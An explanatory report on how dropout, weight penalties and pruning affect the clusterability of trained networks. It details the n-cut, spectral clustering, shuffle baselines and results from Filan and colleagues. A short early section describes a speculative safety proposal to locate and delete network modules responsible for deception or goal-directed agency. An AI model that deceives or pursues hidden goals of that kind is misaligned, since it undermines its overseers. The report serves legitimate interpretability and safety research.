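# How dropout, weight decay and pruning affect the clusterability of trained neural networks

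## Background: groups of neurons, ordinary training choices and the idea of removal

Clusterability is how well a neural network divides into groups of neurons with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan, Casper and colleagues defined it in terms of a network's learned weights and measured it in image classifiers, most of them small. They trained some networks with dropout and some with a penalty on large weights, and they pruned many by deleting small weights. Engineers adopted these methods for other reasons, so any effect on clusterability is incidental. Clusterability interests AI safety researchers because, if a network divides into such groups, someone might be able to remove an unwanted ability by deleting the group responsible for it.

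### The parts of a network

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results along with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. One very common choice, ReLU, outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. For example, if a neuron has inputs 2 and 3, weights 0.5 and −0.2, and no bias, the sum is 0.4, so its output, or activation, is also 0.4. If the second weight were −0.5, the sum would be −0.5 and the activation would be zero. A weight close to zero is nearly the same as no connection, so weights can serve as a rough map of which neurons affect which.

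Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its inputs. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues, 2025) writes a layer as y = φ(Wx + b), where x is the list of inputs, W the table of weights, b the biases and φ the nonlinear function. Training sets the weights using one small batch of examples at a time. For each batch, the network makes predictions, a loss function measures how far the predictions are from the right answers, and gradient descent moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

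The simplest design is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next. The main MLPs that Filan and colleagues trained had four hidden layers (layers between the input and output) of 256 neurons each. In these networks, 65,536 weights connect each hidden layer to the next, and the design does not divide the neurons into groups.

A convolutional network (CNN) suits images better than an MLP. Each of its filters is a small grid of weights that slides across the image, unchanged from one position to the next, and responds wherever a certain pattern appears. The pattern might be an edge in an early layer or a whole letter in a later one. The map of responses from one filter is called a channel. When Filan and colleagues represented a CNN as a graph, they used channels as the nodes, whereas for an MLP they used single neurons.

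Language models mostly use a third design, the transformer. Each transformer layer has an attention block, which moves information between the words of a text, followed by an MLP. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) follows earlier work in treating these MLPs as where a language model stores facts. Filan and colleagues measured no transformers, so their results apply to today's language models only by analogy.

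### What the training choices do, and what they are for

A network with many weights can fit its training examples almost perfectly and still do badly on new ones. This is called overfitting, and dropout was one of the most successful remedies for it. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) turned off each hidden neuron with a probability of one half, choosing again at random each time the network saw a training example. They wanted to prevent co-adaptation, in which a neuron is useful only in combination with particular other neurons. Because any of those other neurons may be turned off, training with dropout favors neurons that are useful in many different combinations.

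After training, all the neurons are active. Hinton and colleagues halved the outgoing weights to compensate for having twice as many active neurons. The usual method now, described in *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* (2026), is to scale up the surviving activations during training instead. Dropout has since become uncommon in the largest models. Liu and colleagues explain that a language model is typically trained on its text about once, which leaves little room for overfitting, and in their experiments dropout made models worse.

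Weight penalties work on the connections. An L2 penalty adds (λ/2) times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, where λ sets its strength. The slope of that extra term for a weight w is λw, so a gradient step of size η takes the weight from w to

(1 − ηλ)w − η × (slope of the original loss).

Each step therefore multiplies the weight by a number slightly below one, then applies the update from the data. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, that number is 0.999, so a weight that made no difference to the predictions would lose about 63% of its size in 1,000 steps.

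Weight decay applies the same shrinkage directly in the update and leaves the loss unchanged. For plain gradient descent, the two methods are equivalent once λ is adjusted for the step size. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) showed that they differ under Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. If the penalty is in the loss, Adam divides the penalty's gradient too, so weights with large gradients shrink less than the rest. Weight decay applied separately shrinks every weight at the same rate. Filan and colleagues trained their MLPs with Adam and an L2 penalty, but the standard for language models is AdamW, which is Adam with separate weight decay. Findings from one setup may not hold for the other.

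Textbooks present weight decay and the L2 penalty as ways to prevent overfitting by keeping weights from growing, and *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) still introduces the L2 penalty that way. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) argue in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* that weight decay instead helps by changing the course of training. In language models, they say, it lowers the training loss and makes low-precision training more stable.

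The claim that weight decay stabilizes training needs qualification. As a network trains, the loss surface tends to curve more sharply until gradient steps start to overshoot. Saether, Kolic and colleagues found in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* (2026) that weight decay slows this sharpening and, in CNNs, damps the oscillations that follow, but that training still ends up overshooting. Weight decay has stayed in use, whatever the right explanation for its benefits, and *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* (2025) lists it among the methods that large language models rely on instead of dropout.

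An L1 penalty adds the sum of the absolute values of the weights to the loss. An L2 penalty pulls a weight of 0.01 toward zero a hundred times more weakly than a weight of 1, so small weights often stay nonzero. An L1 penalty pulls equally hard on both and drives many weights to zero or very near it.

Magnitude pruning goes further and sets the smallest weights to exactly zero. This removal is permanent, whereas dropout silences a neuron only for the current training example. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) trained a network, removed every connection whose weight fell below a threshold, then retrained what remained. They wanted to save energy, because fetching weights from memory takes far more energy than doing arithmetic with them, and a large network would drain a phone's battery. They cut one well-known image classifier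 from 61 million weights to 6.7 million without losing accuracy.

Zhu and Gupta (2017), in *To prune, or not to prune*, spread the cutting over the course of training. If sparsity, the fraction of weights removed, is to rise from zero to a final value s, then after a fraction u of the pruning period it stands at

s × (1 − (1 − u)³).

For a target of 90% sparsity, the network has lost about 79% of its weights by the halfway point. The early cuts are fast because redundant connections are plentiful, and the later ones are slow so that further training can repair the damage. Filan and colleagues used a schedule of this kind, up to 90% sparsity. For today's language models, *Learning Structured Sparsity for Large Models* (2026) describes choosing which individual weights to cut either by magnitude, as before, or by criteria computed from a sample of calibration data.

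Nobody designed any of these methods to create modules.

### The hope: delete the group, delete the capability

Richard Ngo set out the safety motive in a 2021 forum post, *Emergent modularity and safety*. Neuroscientists have tied language, memory consolidation and emotional responses to particular regions of the brain, often without knowing how those regions work. Ngo suggests that artificial networks might allow the same kind of partial understanding. The post is about emergent modularity, in which a single network develops distinct parts during training that correspond to particular functions. This differs from a system that engineers assemble from several networks, each with its own training objective, which is modular by design.

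If such parts exist, a safety researcher could look for the one responsible for deception, or for goal-directed agency, and set its weights to zero. Ngo calls this module pruning. It differs from magnitude pruning, which removes small weights anywhere in the network, because it would remove a whole region, including its large weights. In one of Ngo's examples, a language model has learned offensive content from internet text, and its developers delete the neurons most responsible, then continue training on a smaller and more trustworthy collection of text. Ngo also raises the possibility of training a system to misbehave in limited ways so that the misbehavior forms a module, then removing that module. He describes both ideas as speculative.

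A project that began at the 2022 AI Safety Camp, a program for newcomers to safety research, had a related aim. Its opening post, *Introduction*, asks what makes evolution and some machine learning favor modular designs, and whether people could use the answer to build agents whose goals sit in a separate part that is easier to modify and control.

For deletion to work as hoped, three things have to be true:

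1. The capability sits in the group, with no working copy elsewhere in the network.
2. The rest of the network does not depend on the group for anything worth keeping.
3. The network does not easily relearn the capability afterwards.

In neuroscience, a double dissociation is evidence about where a capability sits and what else depends on it. Damage to one region impairs one function and spares another, and damage to a second region does the reverse. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) describes this test as the gold standard for modularity. The test is demanding, but it covers only two functions, and a deletion from a language model might harm many others.

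Relearning raises a different difficulty, because Ngo's proposal partly relies on it. Deleting a large piece of a network will probably hurt wanted abilities too, so the post proposes further training, in the hope that the wanted abilities return and the unwanted one does not. Networks can recover from damage. In Zhu and Gupta's experiment, the accuracy of a heavily pruned image classifier nearly collapsed partway through pruning, then mostly recovered almost as quickly. But they were retraining on the original task with the original data, which is the easiest case for recovery. Their experiment didn't test whether a deleted capability would return when the new data contain little trace of it.

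### Connections are not functions

Groups of connected neurons can differ from groups that perform a function, a distinction this report has so far treated loosely. Filan and colleagues define clusterability from the learned weights, without using the data or activations. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) objected that it remains unclear whether clusters defined in this way correspond to a functional division, and proposed searching directly for the subsets of weights that carry out a given function.

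Béna and Goodman (2025) show in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* that a network can have modular wiring while the functions of its modules remain partly mixed. They built a network from two modules of 25 neurons, showed each module a different picture of a handwritten digit, and allowed only a chosen fraction of the possible connections between the modules. Each module had to recognize its own digit and needed only one other fact from its neighbor, which was whether the two digits had the same parity. Even when only about one in nine of the possible cross-connections existed, which counts as highly modular on the usual network-science score, the modules specialized only weakly. They specialized strongly only when there were almost no connections between them.

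Conversely, a capability can be removable in principle without belonging to any group of neurons, in which case a better clustering of neurons would not help. Suppose a network computes two quantities, a and b, and one neuron holds a + b while another holds a − b. Deleting either neuron damages both quantities, even though the sum of the two neurons depends only on a and their difference depends only on b. Saha and colleagues found something like this in small recurrent networks (networks that feed their own activations back in as inputs) trained on a set of cognitive tasks. In one type of network, deleting selected neurons barely separated two of the tasks, but deleting directions that combined many neurons impaired one task while largely sparing the other.

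There is also reason to doubt that the brain is a good guide here. A commenter on Ngo's post pointed out that nearby neurons in a brain communicate faster and with fewer resources than distant ones, which could encourage local modules, while a standard artificial network has no such difference between connections. Weight penalties and pruning do discourage connections, and Filan and colleagues used pruning partly because pressure to keep connections few is a plausible cause of modularity in biology. But both treat a link inside a potential group the same as an equally strong link between groups, so one should expect groups only where the task lets the network manage without many links between them.

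Dropout does not penalize connections directly, and its effect on clusterability is harder to predict. Liu and colleagues suspect that it leads language models to store several independent copies of a fact, which would make the fact harder to remove even if the network looked modular. Developers could train for modules explicitly, but dropout, weight penalties and pruning may already produce some of this structure as a side effect. Measurements since 2020 can help test whether they do. Even if they do, it may not be safe to remove parts of a network along these divisions.

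## How clusterability is measured

Filan and colleagues measured clusterability by turning a network's weights into a graph, splitting the graph into a fixed number of groups, and calculating how much of the connection strength runs between groups. This number is hard to interpret by itself, because even a random network has some split that is better than the others. Choosing what to compare it with is therefore a large part of the method.

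### From weights to a graph

For an MLP, the weight graph has one node for each neuron, including the input pixels and the outputs. Each neuron shares an edge with every neuron in the adjacent layers and with no others. The edge's weight is the absolute value of the weight connecting the two neurons in the network. MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 pixel images in ten classes, so the graph of one of the main MLPs has 784 + 4 × 256 + 10 = 1,818 nodes and just under 400,000 edges. The graph omits biases and any neuron whose connections have all been pruned.

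Taking absolute values discards the signs of the weights, so a weight of −0.8, which suppresses the receiving neuron, counts as much as a weight of 0.8, which excites it. This makes sense if the aim is only to find out whether one neuron affects another.

The graph of a CNN covers only the hidden convolutional layers, and its nodes are channels. A grid of weights, often 3 × 3, connects each channel to each channel in the next layer. The edge weight is the grid's L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Filan and colleagues also tried the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) and got much the same results. Many CNNs use batch normalization, which divides a channel's values by their typical spread and multiplies them by a learned factor, γ. Filan and colleagues scaled the edge weights in the same way.

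### From the graph to a score

Write Aᵢⱼ for the weight of the edge between neurons i and j. A neuron's degree, dᵢ, is the total weight of its edges. The volume of a group X, vol(X), is the sum of its neurons' degrees, so an edge inside the group counts twice, once for each end. If W(X, rest) is the total weight of the edges that leave X, then for a split into groups X₁ to Xₖ,

n-cut = W(X₁, rest)/vol(X₁) + … + W(Xₖ, rest)/vol(Xₖ).

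Each term is between 0 and 1. Dividing the sum by k gives the crossing share, which Filan and colleagues explain as a probability. Each edge is split into two stubs, one at each end, and both stubs get the edge's full weight. If one of the k groups is chosen at random, and then one of its stubs is chosen with probability proportional to weight, the crossing share is the probability that the stub belongs to an edge leading out of the group.

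Dividing by volume discourages partitions that isolate a single neuron. Minimizing the weight of the cut edges alone often produces such partitions, as von Luxburg (2007) explains in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*. When a neuron is in a group by itself, all its edge weight goes outside the group, so the group adds 1 to the n-cut, the most any group can add.

Finding the split with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that always works. Filan and colleagues used an approximation called spectral clustering. It relies on eigenvectors, which are lists of numbers that a matrix rescales without otherwise changing; the scaling factor is the eigenvalue. The steps are:

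1. Form the normalized Laplacian, L = I − D⁻¹A, where A is the table of edge weights, D has the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and I is the identity matrix.
2. Find the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector gives every neuron a number, and a small eigenvalue means that strongly connected neurons have similar numbers.
3. Treat each neuron's k numbers as the coordinates of a point.
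4. Group the points with k-means, which alternates between assigning each point to the nearest of k centers and moving each center to the average of its points.
5. Compute the n-cut of the groups.

Von Luxburg derives this procedure from the n-cut. Finding the split with the lowest n-cut can be written as a search over vectors that are constant on each group. Letting the vectors take any values makes the problem easy, and the eigenvectors solve it. K-means then turns their values into groups.

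This method is not guaranteed to find a good split. Von Luxburg describes ladder-shaped graphs on which a close relative of it cuts many edges when cutting two would be enough. A measured n-cut is therefore only an upper limit on the lowest possible n-cut, and a high value may reflect either a poor split or a network that is hard to divide. The result also depends on where the k-means centers start. Filan and colleagues normally used ten random starts, but they needed 100 for large image classifiers, whose clusterings were less stable.

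### A worked example

As an example, suppose a network has three layers, a, b and c, of two neurons each. One group contains a1, b1 and c1, and the other contains a2, b2 and c2. Every connection within a group has weight 1, and every connection between the groups has weight 0.25.

Neurons a1 and c1 each have degree 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. Neuron b1 connects to both neighboring layers, so its degree is 2.5. The first group's volume is 1.25 + 2.5 + 1.25 = 5, and the second group's is the same by symmetry. Four edges with a total weight of 1 cross between the groups, so the n-cut is 1/5 + 1/5 = 0.4 and the crossing share is 0.2.

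Spectral clustering easily finds the two groups in this network. The smallest eigenvalue of L is always 0, and its eigenvector has the same entry for every neuron, so it doesn't help separate them. The next eigenvalue is 0.4, and its eigenvector has entries of +1 for the first group and −1 for the second. The second eigenvalue is a lower bound on the n-cut of any split in two, so no other such split of this network can have a lower n-cut.

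### The same function with a different score

If we multiply b1's incoming weights (and its bias, if it has one) by 4 and divide its outgoing weights by 4, the network still computes the same function. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so b1's activation becomes four times as large, and the smaller outgoing weights exactly cancel the change.

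Its graph is different, though. The crossing edges now weigh 1.5625 in total, and the two groups have volumes of 10.0625 and 5.5625, so the n-cut for the same groups rises from 0.4 to about 0.44. The best split has also changed, because c1 now has equally strong links to b1 and b2. Moving c1 into the second group lowers the n-cut to about 0.42. Someone who planned to delete the first group would delete c1 in one version of the network and keep it in the other, although the two versions behave identically on every input.

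Multiplying a hidden ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant, doesn't change the function the network computes. Each function therefore corresponds to infinitely many weight graphs, which can have different n-cuts. Two training methods could produce different n-cuts only because they scale the weights differently. For instance, an L2 penalty favors balance between a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. Filan and colleagues' standard measurements of MLPs use the trained weights without rescaling them, so they don't rule out this explanation.

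They dealt with the problem in a separate experiment, which trained networks to be clusterable by adding small eigenvalues of the Laplacian to the loss. Training could have lowered those eigenvalues just by rescaling neurons, without making the network more modular. To prevent this, they rescaled every hidden neuron after each gradient step so that the squares of its incoming weights and bias summed to 2, and adjusted the outgoing weights to compensate. They chose this value to match a common way of initializing ReLU networks. Applying the same rule to both versions of the example network, with zero biases, makes them identical, and the n-cut is 0.4 again.

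*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (Qian, Liang and Fiete, 2025) partly remedies this by scaling each neuron's incoming weights to a norm of 1, then clustering the neurons of each layer by how similar their inputs are. This cancels the factor of 4 on b1's incoming weights but not the division by 4 on its outgoing weights, which still affects how the neurons of layer c cluster.

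### What to compare the score with

If all the weights were equal and each of 12 groups contained an equal share of every layer's neurons, 11/12 of each group's edge weight would cross its boundary and the n-cut would be 11. Filan and colleagues set k, the number of groups, to 12 and found n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4 in MLPs with random initial weights. Before training, a small CNN scored 10.90 to 10.95 and a deeper VGG-style CNN scored 8.45 to 8.63. Because untrained scores differ between architectures, raw scores from different architectures are not comparable.

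Random initialization is thus the simplest baseline. A trained network with a lower n-cut than this baseline has become more clusterable in absolute terms. The architecture alone cannot explain the difference, and neither can uniform scaling of the weights, since multiplying them all by the same number leaves the n-cut unchanged. But training may also have made the weights more unequal, with many tiny ones and a few large ones. That can lower the n-cut even if the large weights are scattered at random, because there are more low-weight edges to cut.

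To test for this, Filan and colleagues measured relative clusterability, which compares a trained network with shuffled copies of itself. They shuffled all the entries of each weight matrix (or, for CNNs, which channels each grid of weights connected) and clustered each shuffled network from scratch. A shuffled copy has exactly the same weights in each layer as the original, zeros included, so if the trained network scores lower than its copies, the arrangement of its weights must matter.

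The example network fails the test. Its weights can be arranged within their layers in 36 ways, and six of those arrangements allow a split with an n-cut of 0.4. About one shuffle in six would match the original network's n-cut, so a crossing share of 0.2 is not unusually low for a network this small.

Full shuffles also even out the differences between neurons, since a neuron with unusually strong connections in the trained network loses them in the shuffled copy. In MNIST images, for example, the corner pixels are almost always blank, so the data barely affect their weights, while the weights of central pixels change a great deal. Differences like these could produce some relative clusterability even in a network that isn't divided into groups.

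Pruned networks need a further baseline, because pruning leaves a pattern of zeros that might itself be clusterable. Filan and colleagues kept every zero in place and shuffled only the surviving weights. If a trained network still scores lower than these shuffled copies, its clusterability depends partly on which surviving connections are strong, not only on which connections survived. They found this in representative pruned MLPs. Before pruning, hardly any weights are exactly zero, so this baseline is almost the same as the full shuffle.

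Filan and colleagues usually made 50 shuffles of each network. An earlier version of their work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), used 320 and set k at 4. The p-value estimates how often a shuffled network would score as low as the trained one. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions*, a paper on protein structures, gives the classical formula for such tests, which in this case becomes

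p = (1 + number of shuffles with an n-cut at least as low) / (1 + number of shuffles).

The added ones keep p above zero. A network that scores below all 50 of its shuffles has p = 1/51, or just under 0.02, and one that scores below all 320 has p = 1/321, or about 0.003. These are the lowest possible values, so p doesn't show how far below its shuffles such a network scores.

The Z-score is the network's n-cut minus the average n-cut of its shuffles, divided by the shuffles' standard deviation. One MLP in the 2020 paper, trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, had an n-cut of 2.185. Its shuffles averaged 2.335 with a standard deviation of 0.027, which gives a Z-score of about −5.6. The crossing share was only slightly lower for the network than for its shuffles, at 55% against 58%. A Z-score this far from zero can result from shuffles with very similar n-cuts as easily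 as from a very modular network. It also shouldn't be converted into a probability using the normal curve, because the paper reports that some of the shuffle distributions had two peaks or a long tail.

The p-values in the 2020 paper's tables of individual MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks all equal (1 + 10m)/321 for some whole number m. They go from 0.003 to 0.034, 0.065 and 0.097, skipping values such as 0.006 and 0.009. This is odd, because counts from 320 separate shuffles should not move in steps of ten. The pattern suggests that the tables rest on 32 distinct shuffles, each counted ten times, in which case the lowest possible p-value was about 0.03. The main results of the 2021 paper use different networks and sets of 50 shuffles.

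### The number of groups, and stray fragments

The choice of k, the number of clusters, can change whether a network is judged clusterable. The 2020 paper includes results at four values of k for pruned MLPs trained without dropout, ten on MNIST and ten on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

| k | Average n-cut, MNIST | Average n-cut of shuffles, MNIST | Crossing share, MNIST | MNIST networks below all shuffles | CIFAR-10 networks below all shuffles |
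|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.330 | 0.17 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 4 | 2.000 | 2.042 | 0.50 | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 7 | 4.556 | 4.710 | 0.65 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 10 | 7.137 | 7.397 | 0.71 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

At k = 2, none of the MNIST or Fashion-MNIST networks is relatively clusterable. This is probably because the two-way split with the lowest n-cut separates the early layers from the late ones. Shuffling within layers never changes the total weight between one layer and the next, so such a split has exactly the same n-cut in the trained network and in its shuffled copies. In the shuffled networks, only about a sixth of the edge weight crosses the boundary. This is evidence for the explanation, because shuffling destroys any groups within the layers, so a split running through all the layers should cut a much larger share.

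The CIFAR-10 results are harder to explain. At k = 2, nine of the ten networks scored below all their shuffles, though the average difference was small (0.306 against 0.313 for the shuffles). At k = 4, the same networks scored higher than their shuffles on average. Filan and colleagues conjecture that their findings hold for any k that is neither very small nor close to the number of neurons. The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST results fit this conjecture, since they broadly agree at k = 4, 7 and 10, but they don't show that 12 is the right choice of k.

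Qian and colleagues set the number of groups at the point where the sorted eigenvalues make their biggest jump. If a graph falls into four nearly separate groups, for example, four eigenvalues are close to 0 and the rest are much larger. The team trained small networks on four unrelated functions at once, so they could check the result against the four groups that a modular solution should have. This check isn't possible for an image classifier, because the correct number of groups is unknown.

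The n-cut has another fault, which appeared in MLPs trained with an L2 penalty. Filan and colleagues occasionally found n-cuts near zero in these networks, apparently because small groups of neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest. The n-cut gives every group equal weight regardless of its size. Three neurons with weak links to one another and almost none to other neurons have a crossing share near zero, just as a well-separated module of 300 neurons would. Spectral clustering is also very good at finding such fragments because, as von Luxburg shows, each disconnected piece of a graph adds an eigenvalue of exactly zero. A network with 11 tiny disconnected fragments and one large group with no modular structure can have an n-cut of zero at k = 12.

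Filan and colleagues retrained these networks until the n-cut was well above zero. This removed the extreme cases, but it also means their results for the L2 penalty come from a selected set of networks. Retraining would not remove milder cases, in which two or three of the 12 groups are fragments that lower the score by two or three points.

### The modularity score Q

Many other studies use a score called Q. Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, introduced it to judge how well a network divides into communities. For each group i, let eᵢ be the fraction of all edge weight that lies inside the group, and let aᵢ be the group's volume as a fraction of the total volume. Then

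Q = (e₁ − a₁²) + … + (eₖ − aₖ²).

If edges were placed without regard to the groups, a fraction aᵢ² of the weight would be expected to fall inside group i. Q measures how far the weight inside groups exceeds this expectation. It is 0 when the groups hold no more weight than expected, and it cannot exceed 1. Newman and Girvan typically found values between 0.3 and 0.7 in networks with strong communities. For example, the friendships in a karate club that later split gave a Q of about 0.4 for a division into two groups.

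In the example network, each group holds 40% of the edge weight and half of the volume, so Q = 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Rescaling b1 changes Q to about 0.26 for the same groups, so Q has the same weakness as the n-cut. When all k groups have equal volume, Q equals 1 − 1/k minus the crossing share, so it carries the same information as the n-cut. An untrained MLP with a crossing share of 0.86 at k = 12 would then have a Q of only about 0.06.

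The scores differ more when groups are unequal. A tiny disconnected fragment can lower the n-cut by almost 1 but adds almost nothing to Q, since it holds very little of the edge weight. *Identification of Community Structures in Networks Employing a Modified Divisive Algorithm* (2025) lists two advantages of Q over the normalized cut: it avoids the bias toward groups of equal size, and it can be used to choose the number of groups. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses Q to choose the number of groups, trying every k from 2 to 10 with five random starts each and keeping the split with the highest Q. Its version of Q also retains the signs of the weights, so positive links within a group raise Q and negative links lower it.

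Q compares a network with a random one in which every node keeps its degree, as *Declining Modularity of Intellectual Bases During the Emergence of Research Areas* (2026) explains. This baseline controls for differences in degree between neurons, which full shuffles smooth out. However, it is not ideal for neural networks, because it allows edges between neurons in the same layer or in non-adjacent layers, and an MLP has none. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) applied Q to similarities in how neurons behave instead of to weights, and they also doubted that this baseline suited their case.

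A high Q can also arise by chance. *Quality functions in community detection* (2007) reports that the highest achievable Q tends to grow with network size, and that random graphs can reach very high values. Searching over many splits and several values of k makes a high Q by chance more likely, so a fair test would run the same search on the shuffled networks.

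## Whether trained networks are more clusterable than random ones

Networks trained without dropout, weight penalties or pruning show the effect of training alone. Filan and colleagues trained five such networks for each row of the table below and split each into 12 groups. The untrained range comes from 100 randomly initialized networks of each design. The shuffled score is the average over shuffled copies of the trained networks.

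| Network and dataset | N-cut, untrained | N-cut, trained | N-cut, shuffled | Networks below all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 10.2–10.4 | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, Fashion-MNIST | 10.2–10.4 | 9.88 | 10.08 | 5 of 5 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | 10.90–10.95 | 10.69 | 10.67 | 0 of 5 |
| Small CNN, Fashion-MNIST | 10.90–10.95 | 10.64 | 10.67 | 1 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 8.45–8.63 | 8.19 | 3.82 | 0 of 5 |

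### Small image classifiers

The MLPs became more clusterable in both the absolute and the relative sense. On MNIST, training lowered the n-cut from about 10.3 to 10.02, and shuffling the trained weights raised it only to 10.17. So roughly half of the drop comes from the weights becoming more unequal and half from their arrangement. The same is true on Fashion-MNIST. All ten networks scored below all 50 shuffles, which a random arrangement would do only about once in 51 tries, so luck can't explain the result.

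The effect is small. In the MNIST networks, 83.5% of an average group's edge weight leads out of the group, compared with 84.7% in the shuffled copies. The effect also does not appear in every MLP. Filan and colleagues trained ten smaller networks, with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, on MNIST images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. Their average score was 10.020, compared with 10.035 for their shuffled copies, and only two of the ten networks scored lower than all of their own shuffled copies.

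Blank corner pixels could account for some of the gap on MNIST, but they can't be the only cause of such gaps, because the gap was larger on a task without images. In that task, an MLP received two numbers, x and y, and had to output 512 polynomials. Each was the sum of a different subset of nine terms such as x, y² and x²y, so the network could compute each term once and reuse it. The n-cut was 9.81, against 10.19 for the shuffles, and each of the five networks had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles. Even here, some of the gap may come from differences between neurons, because outputs that add up more terms probably need larger weights.

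The gap was also larger when MLPs had to add two different digits shown side by side (9.87 against 10.31) than when both digits belonged to the same class (10.04 against 10.10). This fits the idea that groups form where parts of a network can work independently.

Training made the small CNNs more clusterable, but they were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies. The sizes of their weights, regardless of arrangement, explain the whole drop in n-cut. One of the ten networks scored below all its shuffles, but chance alone would produce at least one such result among ten networks nearly one time in five. The graphs of these CNNs contain only three layers of 64 channels and omit the final layers, which turn image features into a decision, so the n-cut would not reflect any groups there.

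Shuffling the weights of a trained VGG lowered its crossing share from 68% to 32%, so the trained network was far less clusterable than a random arrangement of the same weights. The likely reason is that a few of its weights are enormous. Suppose two channels share an edge of weight 100, and each has other edges that add up to 5. As a group, the pair has a volume of 210 and only 10 units of weight leading out, so it adds less than 0.05 to the n-cut. Shuffling scatters the largest weights, which can create many isolated pairs like this, and 11 of the 12 groups could be such pairs. In the trained network, the largest weights may meet at the same few channels, so that separating any pair also cuts other large edges.

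If this explanation is right, the shuffled VGGs score well because of tiny fragments, and comparing them with the trained ones is little help in determining whether the trained ones contain larger groups. The comparison with untrained networks is also unclear. Filan and colleagues describe the VGGs trained without pruning as no more clusterable than at initialization, but the average of 8.19 for those without regularization is below the untrained range.

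### Larger classifiers trained on ImageNet

Filan and colleagues also measured six published models that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They had one copy of each model and compared it with 100 shuffled versions of it.

| Model | N-cut | Average n-cut of shuffles | Standard deviation of shuffles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.800 | 8.213 | 0.019 | 0.413 |
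| VGG-19 | 7.330 | 7.655 | 0.043 | 0.325 |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| ResNet-34 | 6.318 | 6.375 | 0.001 | 0.057 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.125 | 4.185 | 0.001 | 0.060 |
| Inception-V3 | 2.906 | 2.938 | 0.007 | 0.032 |

The first five models scored below all 100 of their shuffles. Inception-V3 has a p-value of 0.02 because one of its shuffles did at least as well. So all six are more clusterable than chance would predict, but some of the differences are tiny. ResNet-50's crossing share is 34.4%, against 34.9% for its shuffles. This half-point gap is about 60 standard deviations because the shuffles hardly vary. ResNet-18's gap is ten times as large but only about two standard deviations.

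The low n-cuts of ResNet-50 and Inception-V3 mostly reflect their design, since their shuffled copies score nearly as low. Filan and colleagues attribute Inception-V3's score to its modular architecture, in which many layers split into parallel branches. Depth probably matters too, because a deep network can be cut into 12 blocks of consecutive layers, with edges crossing only between neighboring blocks. Shuffling leaves the n-cut of such a split unchanged, as it does for the two-way splits of MLPs. This would explain why the shuffles of the two deeper ResNets differ so little from one another and from the trained model. Such blocks would be of little use for deleting a single ability, because nearly everything the network does passes through all of them.

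These models don't isolate the effect of training either. Their usual training recipes include weight decay, and the VGG recipe adds dropout, so some of the gap may come from regularization. Filan and colleagues also didn't report n-cuts for untrained versions.

### Training on random data

Filan and colleagues tested whether gradient descent makes networks clusterable whatever the data, or only when they learn something. They trained MLPs on images of random noise, each with a random label from 0 to 9. Such data has no pattern, so a network can do better than guessing only by memorizing individual images.

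The experiment had three versions, each of which included ten networks trained without dropout. The first used 60,000 images and 20 epochs, or passes through the data. The second extended this to 1,000 epochs. The third made memorization easier by using only 3,000 images, shown in the same order each time, for 100 epochs. The results below are for networks that went through a final phase of pruning.

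| Experiment | Training accuracy | N-cut before pruning | N-cut after pruning | Shuffles of pruned networks | Networks below all shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 images, 20 epochs | 10% | 10.29 | 9.34 | 9.33 | 0 of 10 |
| 60,000 images, 1,000 epochs | 10% | 10.27 | 9.33 | 9.33 | 0 of 10 |
| 3,000 images, 100 epochs | 100% | 10.09 | 8.75 | 9.15 | 10 of 10 |

In the first two experiments, the networks never did better than guessing. Before pruning, their n-cuts stayed within the range for untrained networks, 10.2 to 10.4. Pruning lowered the n-cuts, but no more than it would have if the remaining weights had been in random positions. In the third experiment, every network memorized all its images and had a lower n-cut than every shuffled version of itself.

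With batches of 128 images, the memorizing networks had taken about 2,400 gradient steps before pruning began, compared with about 9,400 in the first experiment and 469,000 in the second, so longer training doesn't explain the result. Gradient descent alone therefore doesn't seem to produce clusterability. Blank pixels can't explain the result either, because every pixel in a noise image is equally variable. Dropout mostly prevented memorization, and only six of the ten networks trained with it scored below all their shuffles.

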